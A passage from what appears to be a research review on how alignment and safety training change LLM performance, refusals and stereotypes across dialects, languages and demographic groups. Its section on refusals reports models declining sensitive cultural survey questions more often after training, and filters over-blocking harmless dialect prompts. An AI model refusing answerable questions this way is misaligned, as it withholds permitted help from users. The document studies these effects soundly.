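This works because applicants in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of a loan, whatever their race. In Chen and colleagues' second example, the lender favours b applicants within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. Firm labels give a gap of 46 points, and weighting by probabilities gives 18.4. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) also points out that probabilities that are accurate on average can still give a biased gap if their errors are related to the outcome.

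Chen and colleagues found that, in real mortgage data, firm labels generally exaggerated the gap, while probabilities tended to understate it. Publishing both estimates would give readers a rough sense of the uncertainty, though the true gap may fall outside that range.

### Translated dialect prompts

A tester can avoid guessing who wrote a message by giving a model the same message in two dialects. This usually requires translation, which may change the tone or meaning as well as the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) used back-translation to separate the effects of dialect from those of tone and meaning.

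The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English and had a Gemini model translate each one into standard American English and then back. Six other models labeled each version positive, negative or neutral. If the first translation had changed the meaning, the back-translation would probably keep the change, and a model might label it differently from the original. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets for which the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. They also kept only tweets whose back-translations native speakers had judged natural.

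| Model | Original and standard version labelled differently, all tweets | The same, stable tweets only | Share of disagreement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 15.1% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 18.6% | 17.3% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 20.5% | 18.5% | 90% |
| Phi-3 | 22.0% | 20.8% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 50.9% | 41.7% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.2% | 47.5% | 89% |

Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement remained, so translation drift seems to explain only a small part of it. The comparison is approximate because native speakers checked only 2,000 of the tweets.

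Some of the remaining disagreement may come from translation rather than dialect. A translator might soften a tweet when putting it into standard English and make it harsher again when translating it back. In a separate check with a smaller sentiment classifier, the standard version got a more positive label than the original 2,154 times and a more negative one 1,091 times. Either the classifier rates African American English as more negative, or the translations were softer.

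DeepSeek-R1 and Llama also often gave different labels to the two African American English versions of a tweet, which suggests that any rewording can change their labels. Comparing two standard English versions of each tweet would show how much the labels differ without a change of dialect.

Prompts written by speakers of the dialect avoid some of these problems, but they are scarce. The paper lists one collection of 346 texts with counterparts by native speakers and another of about 1,200 reasoning prompts that speakers rewrote. With 346 items per cell, a tester would have to allow a wide margin to confirm that training left a gap unchanged.

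The choice of speakers also matters. The three who checked the tweets came from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, and none from the South. Speakers who rewrite existing prompts show how they would phrase someone else's question, which may not be one they would ask.

### Asking people who they are

For questions about users, the best labels come from the users themselves. A tester could recruit volunteers, ask how they identify, and have each of them use the models from before and after safety fine-tuning, in random order. This would come closest to testing the same students before and after a course.

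Self-reports also cover identities that no cue signals. Weeber and colleagues looked for names that signal a non-binary user, but found only names that men and women share, so they relabelled that group "unisex". However, volunteers who self-report may differ from other users, and Lamy and colleagues note that people may hide their identity for fear of discrimination.

The main objection to labeling users is privacy. A company that links people's religion, disability or sexuality to their conversations creates a record that could leak or be used for other purposes. Agreeing to use a chatbot does not mean agreeing to let its developer sort users by race. Guessing their race from their name or dialect doesn't solve this, because they haven't agreed to that either.

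European law now allows some collection of this kind. Amendments to the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, extend the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and reduce bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm DLA Piper says developers of high-risk systems may use such data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively. This is a reason to try a fixed set of invented prompts first.

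In January 2026, European data protection authorities supported the proposal's practical aims but insisted that it must not weaken fundamental rights, according to Mondaq. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, concludes that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

One reply is that a lack of identity data also harms people. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm disabled people. A developer can't measure that harm without some way to identify disabled users. Refusing to collect identities can also lead to less accurate guesses about them. American credit card and car loan companies generally can't ask applicants their race, but they must show that they don't discriminate. Chen and colleagues describe how regulators estimated race from surnames and addresses in a case that ended in a $98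 million fine. The method was controversial, partly because it appeared to exaggerate disparities.

Developers can also deliberately make some labels wrong, so that no record reveals a person's group with certainty. Lamy and colleagues show that flipping each label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) gives differential privacy, a formal limit on what a label can reveal. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1.1, the developer flips about a quarter of the labels.

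For two groups of equal size, the observed gap is then half the true one. The tester can correct for this by doubling the observed gap, but needs four times as many requests for the same precision. This protection works poorly for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of users, only 14% of the users labeled as members would belong to it, and the observed gap would be 12% of the true one.

In OpenAI's study, Eloundou and colleagues avoided collecting users' identities by replaying their first messages with different names attached. A language model compared the replies after personal details were removed, and the published examples came only from public datasets.

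This protects users well, but outsiders can't reproduce the results exactly. Changing the name also doesn't change the writing style or the subject. The automated judge was less reliable for some groups. Its ratings of harmful stereotypes correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

### Groups discovered from errors

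All these methods require someone to choose the groups in advance. An algorithm can instead search the prompts that led to errors for shared features, such as a certain grammatical form in questions about housing. This requires no information about users' identities and may reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. But someone still has to work out whether those prompts have anything to do with a group of people.

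A discovered group must also be tested again on new data, because of regression to the mean. The effect grows with the number of groups compared, and an algorithm can compare very many. If 1,000 possible groups have 50 prompts each and all have a true error rate of 20%, the worst group will have an observed error rate of nearly 40%, which will fall to about 20% on new prompts.

Eloundou and colleagues took this precaution when they used a language model to find differences between replies to different names. They checked the differences on chats they had held back, and set a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing many at once.

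For a before-and-after test, the tester should give the fresh prompts to both checkpoints. The group's definition must depend only on the prompt, because if it depended on the model's answers, prompts could move in or out of the group as the model changed. The tester should also keep the same definition after training instead of searching again. A new search would pick out whichever group then looked worst, so even a model with no real gaps would seem to have one.

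## Task performance across dialects and languages

Alignment training can make a model more accurate for every group of users and still widen the gaps between them. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found this when they tested models on American, Indian and Nigerian English. They compared two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven models that developers made from them by supervised fine-tuning and, in four cases, preference tuning.

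### A guessing game in three kinds of English

The test uses transcripts of a spoken game like Taboo, in which one player describes a secret word without using any word on a list of related ones, and the other tries to guess it. The recordings come from *MD3* (2023), a collection of dialogues from the United States, India and Nigeria. Players could otherwise talk as they liked, so features of their dialects came up naturally. Using natural speech avoids the problems of translated prompts, but the three sets of games differ in more than dialect because different players gave different clues.

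Ryan and colleagues left out games the players lost, cut off each remaining transcript just before the correct guess, and asked the model for the secret word. They counted an answer as correct if it included the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

Before alignment training, accuracy was about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, and it differed by about 1 percentage point across the three kinds of English. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. The table shows the gains from two versions of supervised fine-tuning, both starting from Mistral. The other figures are approximate because they are based on a starting accuracy of exactly 8% for all three groups.

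| | Gain (points) | Accuracy after | Points behind American English | Ratio of errors to American English | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT, American | 29.3 | 37.3% | | | |
| Mistral SFT, Nigerian | 20.3 | 28.3% | 9.0 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Mistral SFT, Indian | 15.2 | 23.2% | 14.1 | 1.22 | 2.0 |
| OpenChat, American | 36.3 | 44.3% | | | |
| OpenChat, Nigerian | 27.9 | 35.9% | 8.4 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
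| OpenChat, Indian | 20.3 | 28.3% | 16.0 | 1.29 | 2.0 |

With equal baselines, the difference starts at 0 and both ratios start at 1, so the gap widened on every scale. Small baseline differences would not change this. The odds ratio would have stayed the same only if accuracy had started at about 3% on Indian English and 8% on American English, a gap of 5 points instead of 1.

Every group still gained a lot, and accuracy on Indian English roughly tripled. Fine-tuning also does not always favour American English. When Ryan and colleagues tested Yi-6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 7.4 points for Indian English, 4.0 for American and 2.4 for Nigerian.

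### Did training create the gap or reveal it?

Accuracy was between 5% and 8%, so a floor effect could have hidden a difference that existed before training. If the odds ratio between American and Indian English had been 2.0 from the start, and Mistral got 8% of the American games right, it would have got about 4% of the Indian ones right, a gap of 4 points. Ryan and colleagues found a gap of about 1 point, which suggests that training created some of the difference. But this is weak evidence. With 300 games per group, for example, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points, so a true gap of 4 points could easily be measured as 1.

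The base models may also have failed because the prompt described the answer format without giving a solved example. Format affected the results for another model, Qwen1.5. Its chat version at first did worse than its base model because it explained each guess and ran into the 10-token limit. When Ryan and colleagues allowed 100 tokens and used the model's own chat format, alignment training improved its score, and it did best on American English.

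Newer evidence suggests that base models do have more difficulty with some dialects. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine base models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. All nine were worse at predicting the African American English text, giving each token a probability about 1.75 times lower on average.

However, text that is hard to predict is not always hard to understand. Deleting 15% of the characters from the standard problems made them even less predictable than the dialect versions. Yet the deletions and Yang's other distortions lowered the finished assistants' accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while African American English lowered it by 3.1. A base model's difficulty in predicting a dialect therefore doesn't show how much worse it would do on a task. Testing Mistral again with several solved examples in the prompt would be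 more informative.

### Nine languages

Ryan and colleagues also tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. One test, Belebele, has the same 900 reading comprehension questions in each language. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the four answer letters, which avoids the format problem. Alignment training improved scores in most languages and never lowered them significantly.

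The paper presents the multilingual result as good news, in contrast to the growing disparity between dialects, but this is partly because it judges the two results by different standards. Tülu 2, an assistant based on Llama 2, improved in all nine languages but improved most in English, so the gap between English and the other languages widened in percentage points. The Mistral-based models improved in all three kinds of English, but most in American English. Both results meet a standard that requires every group to improve, but neither meets one that requires the other groups to improve at least as much as the reference group.

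In the other language test, TyDiQA, a model reads a paragraph and copies out the answer to a question. Tülu improved in six of the nine languages, whereas Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, got significantly worse in six. Bengali scores fell for all four finished assistants, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling, which is also based on Mistral.

Ryan and colleagues attribute these differences to the languages in the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers meant to train an English assistant, but 13.1% of the messages in their data were in other languages, mostly because they included conversations people had shared from ChatGPT. Zephyr's data were 99.9% English. Tülu's data had 71 Bengali messages out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none.

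This explanation fits the question-answering results, but not all of the reading comprehension results. Tülu improved at reading comprehension even in Bengali, and Zephyr's scores did not fall significantly in any language. Perhaps practice with English multiple-choice questions helps a model choose a letter in any language, while copying an answer in Bengali requires practice in writing Bengali. The two assistants also differ in their base models and the rest of their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of language.

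A later experiment isolates the effect of the training data's language on mathematical reasoning. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model on either English examples or examples translated into the language of the test, using the same amount of computing. The benefit of translation varied widely by task. For Olmo 3, translated examples raised average scores in languages other than English by 16.5% on one set of mathematics problems, compared with English examples, but by only 1.2% on a broader test of knowledge.

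Developers can also deliberately reduce the share of other languages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an experiment with removing all multilingual examples from supervised fine-tuning, because the base model was not meant for multilingual tasks.

In their last test, which has no right answers, Ryan and colleagues compared the models' choices on 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before alignment training, but Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The same reversal happened in every model they studied from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Agreement with American opinion also grew relative to agreement with opinion in China and Jordan, but not significantly relative to Germany or Australia.

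### Which part of the training matters?

In the guessing game, most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning significantly improved Zephyr's accuracy on American English but did not significantly change Starling's accuracy for any group.

The study therefore measures the effect of alignment training as a whole, not the effect of safety data alone. Ryan and colleagues used checkpoints that other developers had released and acknowledge that they couldn't test individual changes to the training.

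In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted spellings and words that differ between American and British English in 21 public datasets for alignment training. American forms made up 76% of the total and outnumbered British forms in every dataset. Safety preference data had the highest share of American forms of any category, at 87%.

Nayeem and Rafiei also compared five models before and after alignment training, using pairs of sentences that differ only in a British or American form. The British version was harder to predict for all five models at both stages, and the difference was larger after alignment training. But safety preference data supplied only 0.6% of the forms they counted, so these data are unlikely to explain much of the change. A model that predicts British forms less easily also doesn't necessarily give British users worse answers.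 Nayeem and Rafiei say that only a controlled experiment could show whether alignment training caused the difference.

Preference tuning could still affect performance across dialects through the reward model, a separate model that scores responses. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answers to problems in standard and African American English. Eight scored the answers significantly higher for one dialect, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the reward models favoured standard English for programming and African American English for planning, so their bias is unlikely to steadily widen a gap.

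An assistant may not adopt its reward model's preferences. In Ryan and colleagues' test, Starling's reward model rated the United States above 99.4% of other countries, but the assistant trained with it didn't adopt that ranking. The researchers suggest that questions like those in the test rarely came up during preference tuning.

Nobody appears to have repeated the guessing game on recent models with public checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints after each training stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. OLMo 3 also has a version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Comparing it with the ordinary version could help show whether a dialect gap depends on supervised fine-tuning.

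*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it measures the style of replies instead of their accuracy. The researchers followed ten series of open models through each stage of alignment training, wrote requests in several kinds of English, and measured how far the models adopted the user's variety. A score of 0 means users of a dialect and users of standard English get equally standard replies, while 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do.

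For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after preference tuning. The score for African American English was close to zero before and after. The gap shrank only because the model adapted less to British users, which is levelling down if users want replies in their own variety. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers to say whether they do.

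Although the replies became more equal, Kou and colleagues found that preference tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series, after adjusting for how likely each reply was beforehand.

### Dialect gaps in newer assistants

Several studies have found dialect gaps in finished assistants, but without a baseline they can't show whether training widened them. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to convert exam questions into African American English and tested seven assistants on both versions. GPT-4 answered 85.3% of social science questions correctly in standard English and 71.1% in African American English. The average gap on these questions across the seven assistants was 11 points. Gaps on logic puzzles were smaller (1.8 points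 for GPT-4).

Yang tested eight newer models on about 1,200 reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten, and found smaller gaps. The models scored 1.5 to 5.7 points lower on the dialect versions. The two studies used different questions and ways of producing the dialect, so the smaller gaps don't prove that models have improved.

Yang's results also depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in errors. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in African American English, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 55.9% and 50.2%. GPT-5.5 has the smaller gap in points, but it made 35% more errors in African American English, compared with 13% more for Llama. Across all eight models, the three most accurate made 34% to 57% more errors in African American English, and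 the other five made 5% to 17% more. As models improve, their error rates may be falling proportionally faster in standard English than in African American English.

### Training on dialect data

If models do worse on dialects because they have seen too little of them, an obvious remedy is to train them on more dialect text. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions in standard English. The table compares scores on a set of language tasks with scores on the same tasks after a rule-based program converted them into African American English.

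| | Standard English | Dialect version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap between standard English and dialect narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen3 became much better at the dialect version. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its score in standard English fell, and Gemma got worse at both. Reporting only the change in the gap would have made all three look like successes.

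Even Qwen3's improvement is hard to interpret. Its final score was higher on the dialect version than on the standard version, which suggests that the scores reflect something besides knowledge of the dialect. Painter and colleagues also did not report results for a model given the same instructions without the extra pretraining, so the dialect text may not have caused the improvement. Subsequent preference tuning changed the dialect scores by less than 2 points.

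Fine-tuning on dialect examples as well gave mixed results. Painter and colleagues rewrote the example answers in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Compared with standard examples, these versions lowered Qwen3's score on the African American English tasks to between 52.9 and 58.3, depending on the variety, but raised the scores of Llama and Gemma. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French, points out that base models differ substantially in their command of a dialect, so some may not need the extra training.

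In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on artificial conversations in nine national varieties of English. The model's accuracy at identifying which variety a real text was written in rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. This improvement could help it understand that a British customer who asks for "pants" wants underwear, but Oh and colleagues did not show that the fine-tuned model solved users' problems more accurately.

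Training can also make a model use too much dialect in its replies. The native speakers who advised Oh and colleagues thought models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in their replies, even when users write in that dialect.

Kou and colleagues ran into this problem when they added preference pairs that rewarded replies in African American English or Singlish. Requests with dialect features made up less than 1% of the original data, and adding up to 20,000 pairs had no clear effect. With 60,000, a third of all the pairs, the model matched its users' dialect more, but it also used dialect features with people who had written in standard English. Some versions used up to nine times as many Singlish features as the user had. Kou and colleagues then built pairs that also penalised using more dialect than the user. This increased matching without a detectable rise in the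 model's use of dialect with standard English users or a loss in instruction following.

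## Refusals, filters and stereotypes before and after safety training

The dialect tests mostly counted right and wrong answers, but a model can also fail a group by refusing a question it could have answered. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for such refusals in 26 models, using survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. (This is a separate study from the experiment on document summaries.)

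### Refusals across training stages

The 864 questions come from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of real people. They classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, and 788 as moderate. The other 29 were sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. In one version of the test, the model had to answer as a citizen of a particular country. Its accuracy on a question was

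1 − (distance between the model's answer and the national average ÷ length of the answer scale).

These are the results on sensitive questions for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, answering in English as a citizen:

| Checkpoint | Questions refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference tuning | 18.6% | 0.670 |
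| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, a rise of 26 points. The rise from the base model is only 15 points, but the base model is a doubtful baseline because a response that ignores the question counts as a refusal. Zahraei and colleagues found that several early checkpoints often failed to answer sensitive questions, but no more often than they failed to answer benign ones. That gap appeared only later in training. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning is a better baseline for the later stages, although it had already been trained on refusals.

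The largest jump, 17 points, came during reinforcement learning, where Olmo's Instruct models use no separate category of safety data, so the safety examples may not have caused it directly. There was also only one training run, and the rates are less precise than they would be if every prompt were independent, because the same 29 questions are repeated for each country.

Accuracy on answered questions can rise simply because a model starts refusing questions it used to get wrong. To rule this out for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, Zahraei and colleagues looked only at questions it answered at all four stages. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference tuning.

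They also examined the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers when they refused. On the 29 sensitive questions, these probabilities matched the survey averages slightly better than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 compared with 0.690). This suggests that training hid some knowledge without removing it. But the advantage disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, so it may apply only to a few subjects.

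A small language model identified which responses were refusals. Three people checked 500 of the responses it had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. After correcting for this error, the models refused sensitive questions an average of 6.2 points more often than benign ones, down from 7.3. Most of the change came from two models, and Olmo's gap grew slightly.

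Alignment training does not have to increase refusals. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy of all 26 models on sensitive questions.

### Differences between countries

On sensitive questions, accuracy was lowest for Algeria (0.532) and highest for Palestine (0.731). Zahraei and colleagues write that refusal training disadvantages Algeria by 19.8 points more than Palestine, but that figure is the difference in accuracy. Palestine had the highest refusal rate, at 35.2%, so it was the worst-served country by that measure.

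The questions may also differ between countries, because a World Values Survey question needed data from only four of them to be included. Part of the accuracy gap could therefore come from differences in the questions.

Zahraei and colleagues pool the country results across models and don't break them down by training stage, so we don't know how training changed the gap between countries. It may have raised refusals equally for every country, or most for Palestine. Someone could probably calculate the change from their published data, since they tested all four Olmo checkpoints on every country.

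The countries here are personas named in the prompt, and the prompt's wording affects how often the models refuse. Across all the models, refusals of sensitive questions averaged 24.1% when the model had to answer as a citizen, but 17.6% when it had to say how an average citizen would answer. Neither figure measures how often the models refuse Algerian or Palestinian users, who will rarely ask a chatbot to play someone of their own nationality.

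### Filters and five kinds of English

Guardrails allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison because a tester can switch them on without retraining the model. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested guardrails for image generators on 2,216 prompts for harmful images and 2,400 for harmless ones. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in African American, Chicano, Indian and Jamaican English and in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

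Three of the guardrails are filters that screen prompts before they reach the generator. Without a filter, every prompt gets through in every variety of English, so the gaps start at zero and any gap in this table is also the change in the gap.

| | NSFW-T: harmless prompts blocked | NSFW-T: harmful prompts missed | LatentGuard: harmless blocked | LatentGuard: harmful missed | OpenAI's filter: harmless blocked | OpenAI's filter: harmful missed |
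|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 0.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 0.2% | 71.8% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 0.3% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, blocked harmless prompts twice as often in African American English as in standard English, but missed fewer than half as many harmful ones. In effect, its blocking threshold was lower for that dialect. Compared with standard English, it performed similarly on Indian English and blocked fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English.

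Kim and colleagues conclude that the safety layer is more restrictive and less protective for dialect speakers. This is true of the three filters together, but no single filter was clearly both for any dialect. OpenAI's filter missed slightly more harm in most dialects without blocking more harmless prompts, while NSFW-T and LatentGuard were mostly stricter on dialect prompts. Someone using one image generator would face one of these problems, depending on its filter.

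The filters might react to any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, on a common measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's rate of blocking harmless prompts by less than half a point, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its gaps. But the OpenAI filter's detection of harmful prompts fell by 2.8 points with typos alone, compared with 4.6 points for Jamaican English, so unfamiliarity explains more than half of that drop.

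The translations are a more serious concern. Another model translated the prompts back into standard English, and an automated check found the same content in 98.5% of them. But no native speaker checked whether people would write such prompts. In the African American English version of one prompt, a boy on a skateboard is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". NSFW-T's score for that prompt rose from 0.05 to 0.92, and any score above 0.5 counts as harmful. Some of the penalty may therefore be for slang that the translator added.

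OpenAI's filter also did worse on regional varieties of two other languages. It caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

### Images with and without protection

Two other guardrails act during image generation. PromptGuard adds a trained safety signal to the encoded prompt, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the developing image away from harmful content. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, to generate images from the same prompts with and without each guardrail. Without either guardrail, the images were about equally harmful in every variety of English.

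The researchers counted a harmless request as over-censored if the guardrail made the image clearly less similar to what the standard English prompt had asked for. PromptGuard over-censored 20.2% of the requests in standard English and between 39.7% (Indian) and 49.8% (Chicano) in the dialects. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the rate was about 1% in standard English and slightly lower in all five dialects. The measure is rough, because blur or a change in style can also make an image less similar.

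This gap is much smaller with Safe Latent Diffusion than with PromptGuard, but Safe Latent Diffusion also gives much less protection. One image classifier still classified 54% to 66% of harmful images from dialect prompts as harmful with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 5% to 15% with PromptGuard. A guardrail that rarely changes an image will usually treat dialects equally, so testers should report both the gap and how much harm the guardrail prevents.

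### Balanced training data

To find the cause of the gaps, Kim and colleagues trained their own filters with the same architecture as NSFW-T. They kept the amount of training data constant and varied the share of standard English, with ten runs for each mix.

Filters trained only on standard English blocked harmless prompts at different rates in dialects and in standard English, with an average gap of 11.5 points. Their accuracy in the worst combination of dialect and prompt type averaged 68%. Training on equal shares of all six varieties eliminated the gap and raised the worst accuracy to 99.95%. Even with only 1% dialect examples, the average gap fell to about 0.1 points. The benefit is much clearer here than for language models, where training on dialect text has had mixed results.

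However, the same translator produced the training and test prompts, so the filter may have learned that translator's version of each dialect. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, and the harmless ones started as photo captions. The near-perfect accuracy suggests that the two kinds were easy to tell apart, and real users' prompts would be harder to classify. The experiment shows that unbalanced data can cause such gaps, but not that it caused the gaps in existing filters.

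Developers who have very little dialect data could instead train the filter on those few examples more often. With 0.5% dialect data, this lowered the average gap from 5.2 points to 3.0. Kim and colleagues call it the most practical remedy, but their evidence is weak. The gap's standard deviation between runs was about 6 points, so the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is larger than the 2.2-point improvement.

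### Open and hidden stereotypes

Safety training can also change the stereotypes in a model's answers, and the direction of the change may depend on how openly a question mentions race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with the assistant that Meta made from it. In the explicit prompts, the model rated how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, it matched the words itself. An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements, and should match the negative word with "black" about half the time.

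| | Base model | Assistant | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Implicit: matched "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

Alignment training greatly reduced open agreement with the stereotype but strengthened the implicit association. Assuming every implicit answer assigns the negative word to either "black" or "white", the gap between the two shares grew from 28 points to 83.

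The assistant seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the rate hardly changed, at 93.6%. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the assistant matched the negative word with the Black name only 38.5% of the time. The 91.4% rate therefore doesn't show that the assistant would associate a Black person with weapons. Sun and colleagues still count it as bias because they include any association that someone could plausibly interpret as racial.

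They argue that safety training has no effect here because the assistant doesn't recognise the words as racial. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter assistant on 431 examples in which the words clearly refer to race, its rate of stereotyped matches fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. This supports their explanation for this assistant, but doesn't show that alignment training created the association.

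Some of the increase could come from better instruction following. Suppose the base model had the same association as the assistant but answered at random two thirds of the time. It would then match "black" with the negative word in

2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 91.4% = 64%

of its answers, which is what Sun and colleagues measured. The same assumption predicts 36% agreement with the explicit statements, well below the 49.6% they found, so the fall in open agreement looks more secure. On the other hand, they examined the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter models and found that the base model represented the words as race and colour about equally, while the assistant leaned towards colour. That suggests training changed more than the ability to follow instructions.

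The fall in open agreement may not apply to smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter assistant still gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts.

### Preference tuning and African American English

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the preference tuning themselves, so they knew exactly what had changed between the two tests. They gave a model a tweet in African American English and a version in standard English, each followed by words such as "He is". They then compared the probabilities of various personality traits as the next words:

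association = average of log [P(trait after the African American English tweet) / P(trait after the standard version)].

A positive score links the trait with African American English, a negative score links it with standard English, and zero means no difference. To measure open stereotypes, the researchers replaced the tweets with words for racial groups.

Before preference tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. Three methods of preference tuning left this pattern largely intact, as did more rounds of training and two other preference datasets. Mistral started with a different pattern, which also barely changed.

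After direct preference optimization, the average score on matched tweets rose by 0.175 for Llama and 0.044 for Mistral. The scores are logarithms, so the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 19% for Llama and 4% for Mistral. When the racial groups were named openly, the average scores fell by 0.365 and 0.116, so open associations changed more than hidden ones. The exception was a Llama model that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, where the average scores changed by only about 0.05 for hidden associations and 0.03 for open ones.

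These averages combine good and bad traits. If the scores for all traits shifted towards African American English by the same amount, the average would rise, but the model would be no more or less favourable to its speakers. The relationship between the traits' scores and their favourability is more informative, and it stayed much the same.

In a test of occupations, almost every model linked less prestigious jobs with African American English when the tweets in the two dialects had different content, so the result could partly reflect what the tweets were about.

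Finally, they translated about 75,000 preference examples into African American English and trained Llama on them. This moved both trait and occupation scores towards African American English, but the general pattern remained.

### Why the two studies differ

Sun and colleagues found a large change and Barnhart and colleagues found a small one, but the two studies tested very different amounts of training. Sun and colleagues tested Meta's assistant, which had gone through a long alignment process, whereas Barnhart and colleagues ran a short round of preference tuning that left most of the model's weights unchanged. Neither study compared training with and without safety data, so neither isolates the effect of those data.

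The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because both teams tested the same finished assistant, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and it looked extremely biased on one test and fairly neutral on the other. In the word-matching test, it gave the stereotyped answer 97.3% of the time. In the dialect test, how favourable a trait was affected its scores less than it affected those of most other versions of Llama 3, though nearly all traits had become more strongly linked with standard English.

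This is partly because Sun and colleagues counted the answers a model chose, while Barnhart and colleagues compared probabilities. Suppose training raises the probability of a stereotyped match from 45% to 55% on every prompt. If the model always gives its most likely answer, its rate of stereotyped matches will go from 0% to 100%, but a measure based on probabilities will show only a modest change.

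The dialect test also has a more trustworthy baseline, because a base model can continue "He is" without being able to follow instructions. But the dialect test concerns a way of speaking, while the other test concerns an ambiguous pair of words, so a change in one needn't appear in the other.

### The target and the user

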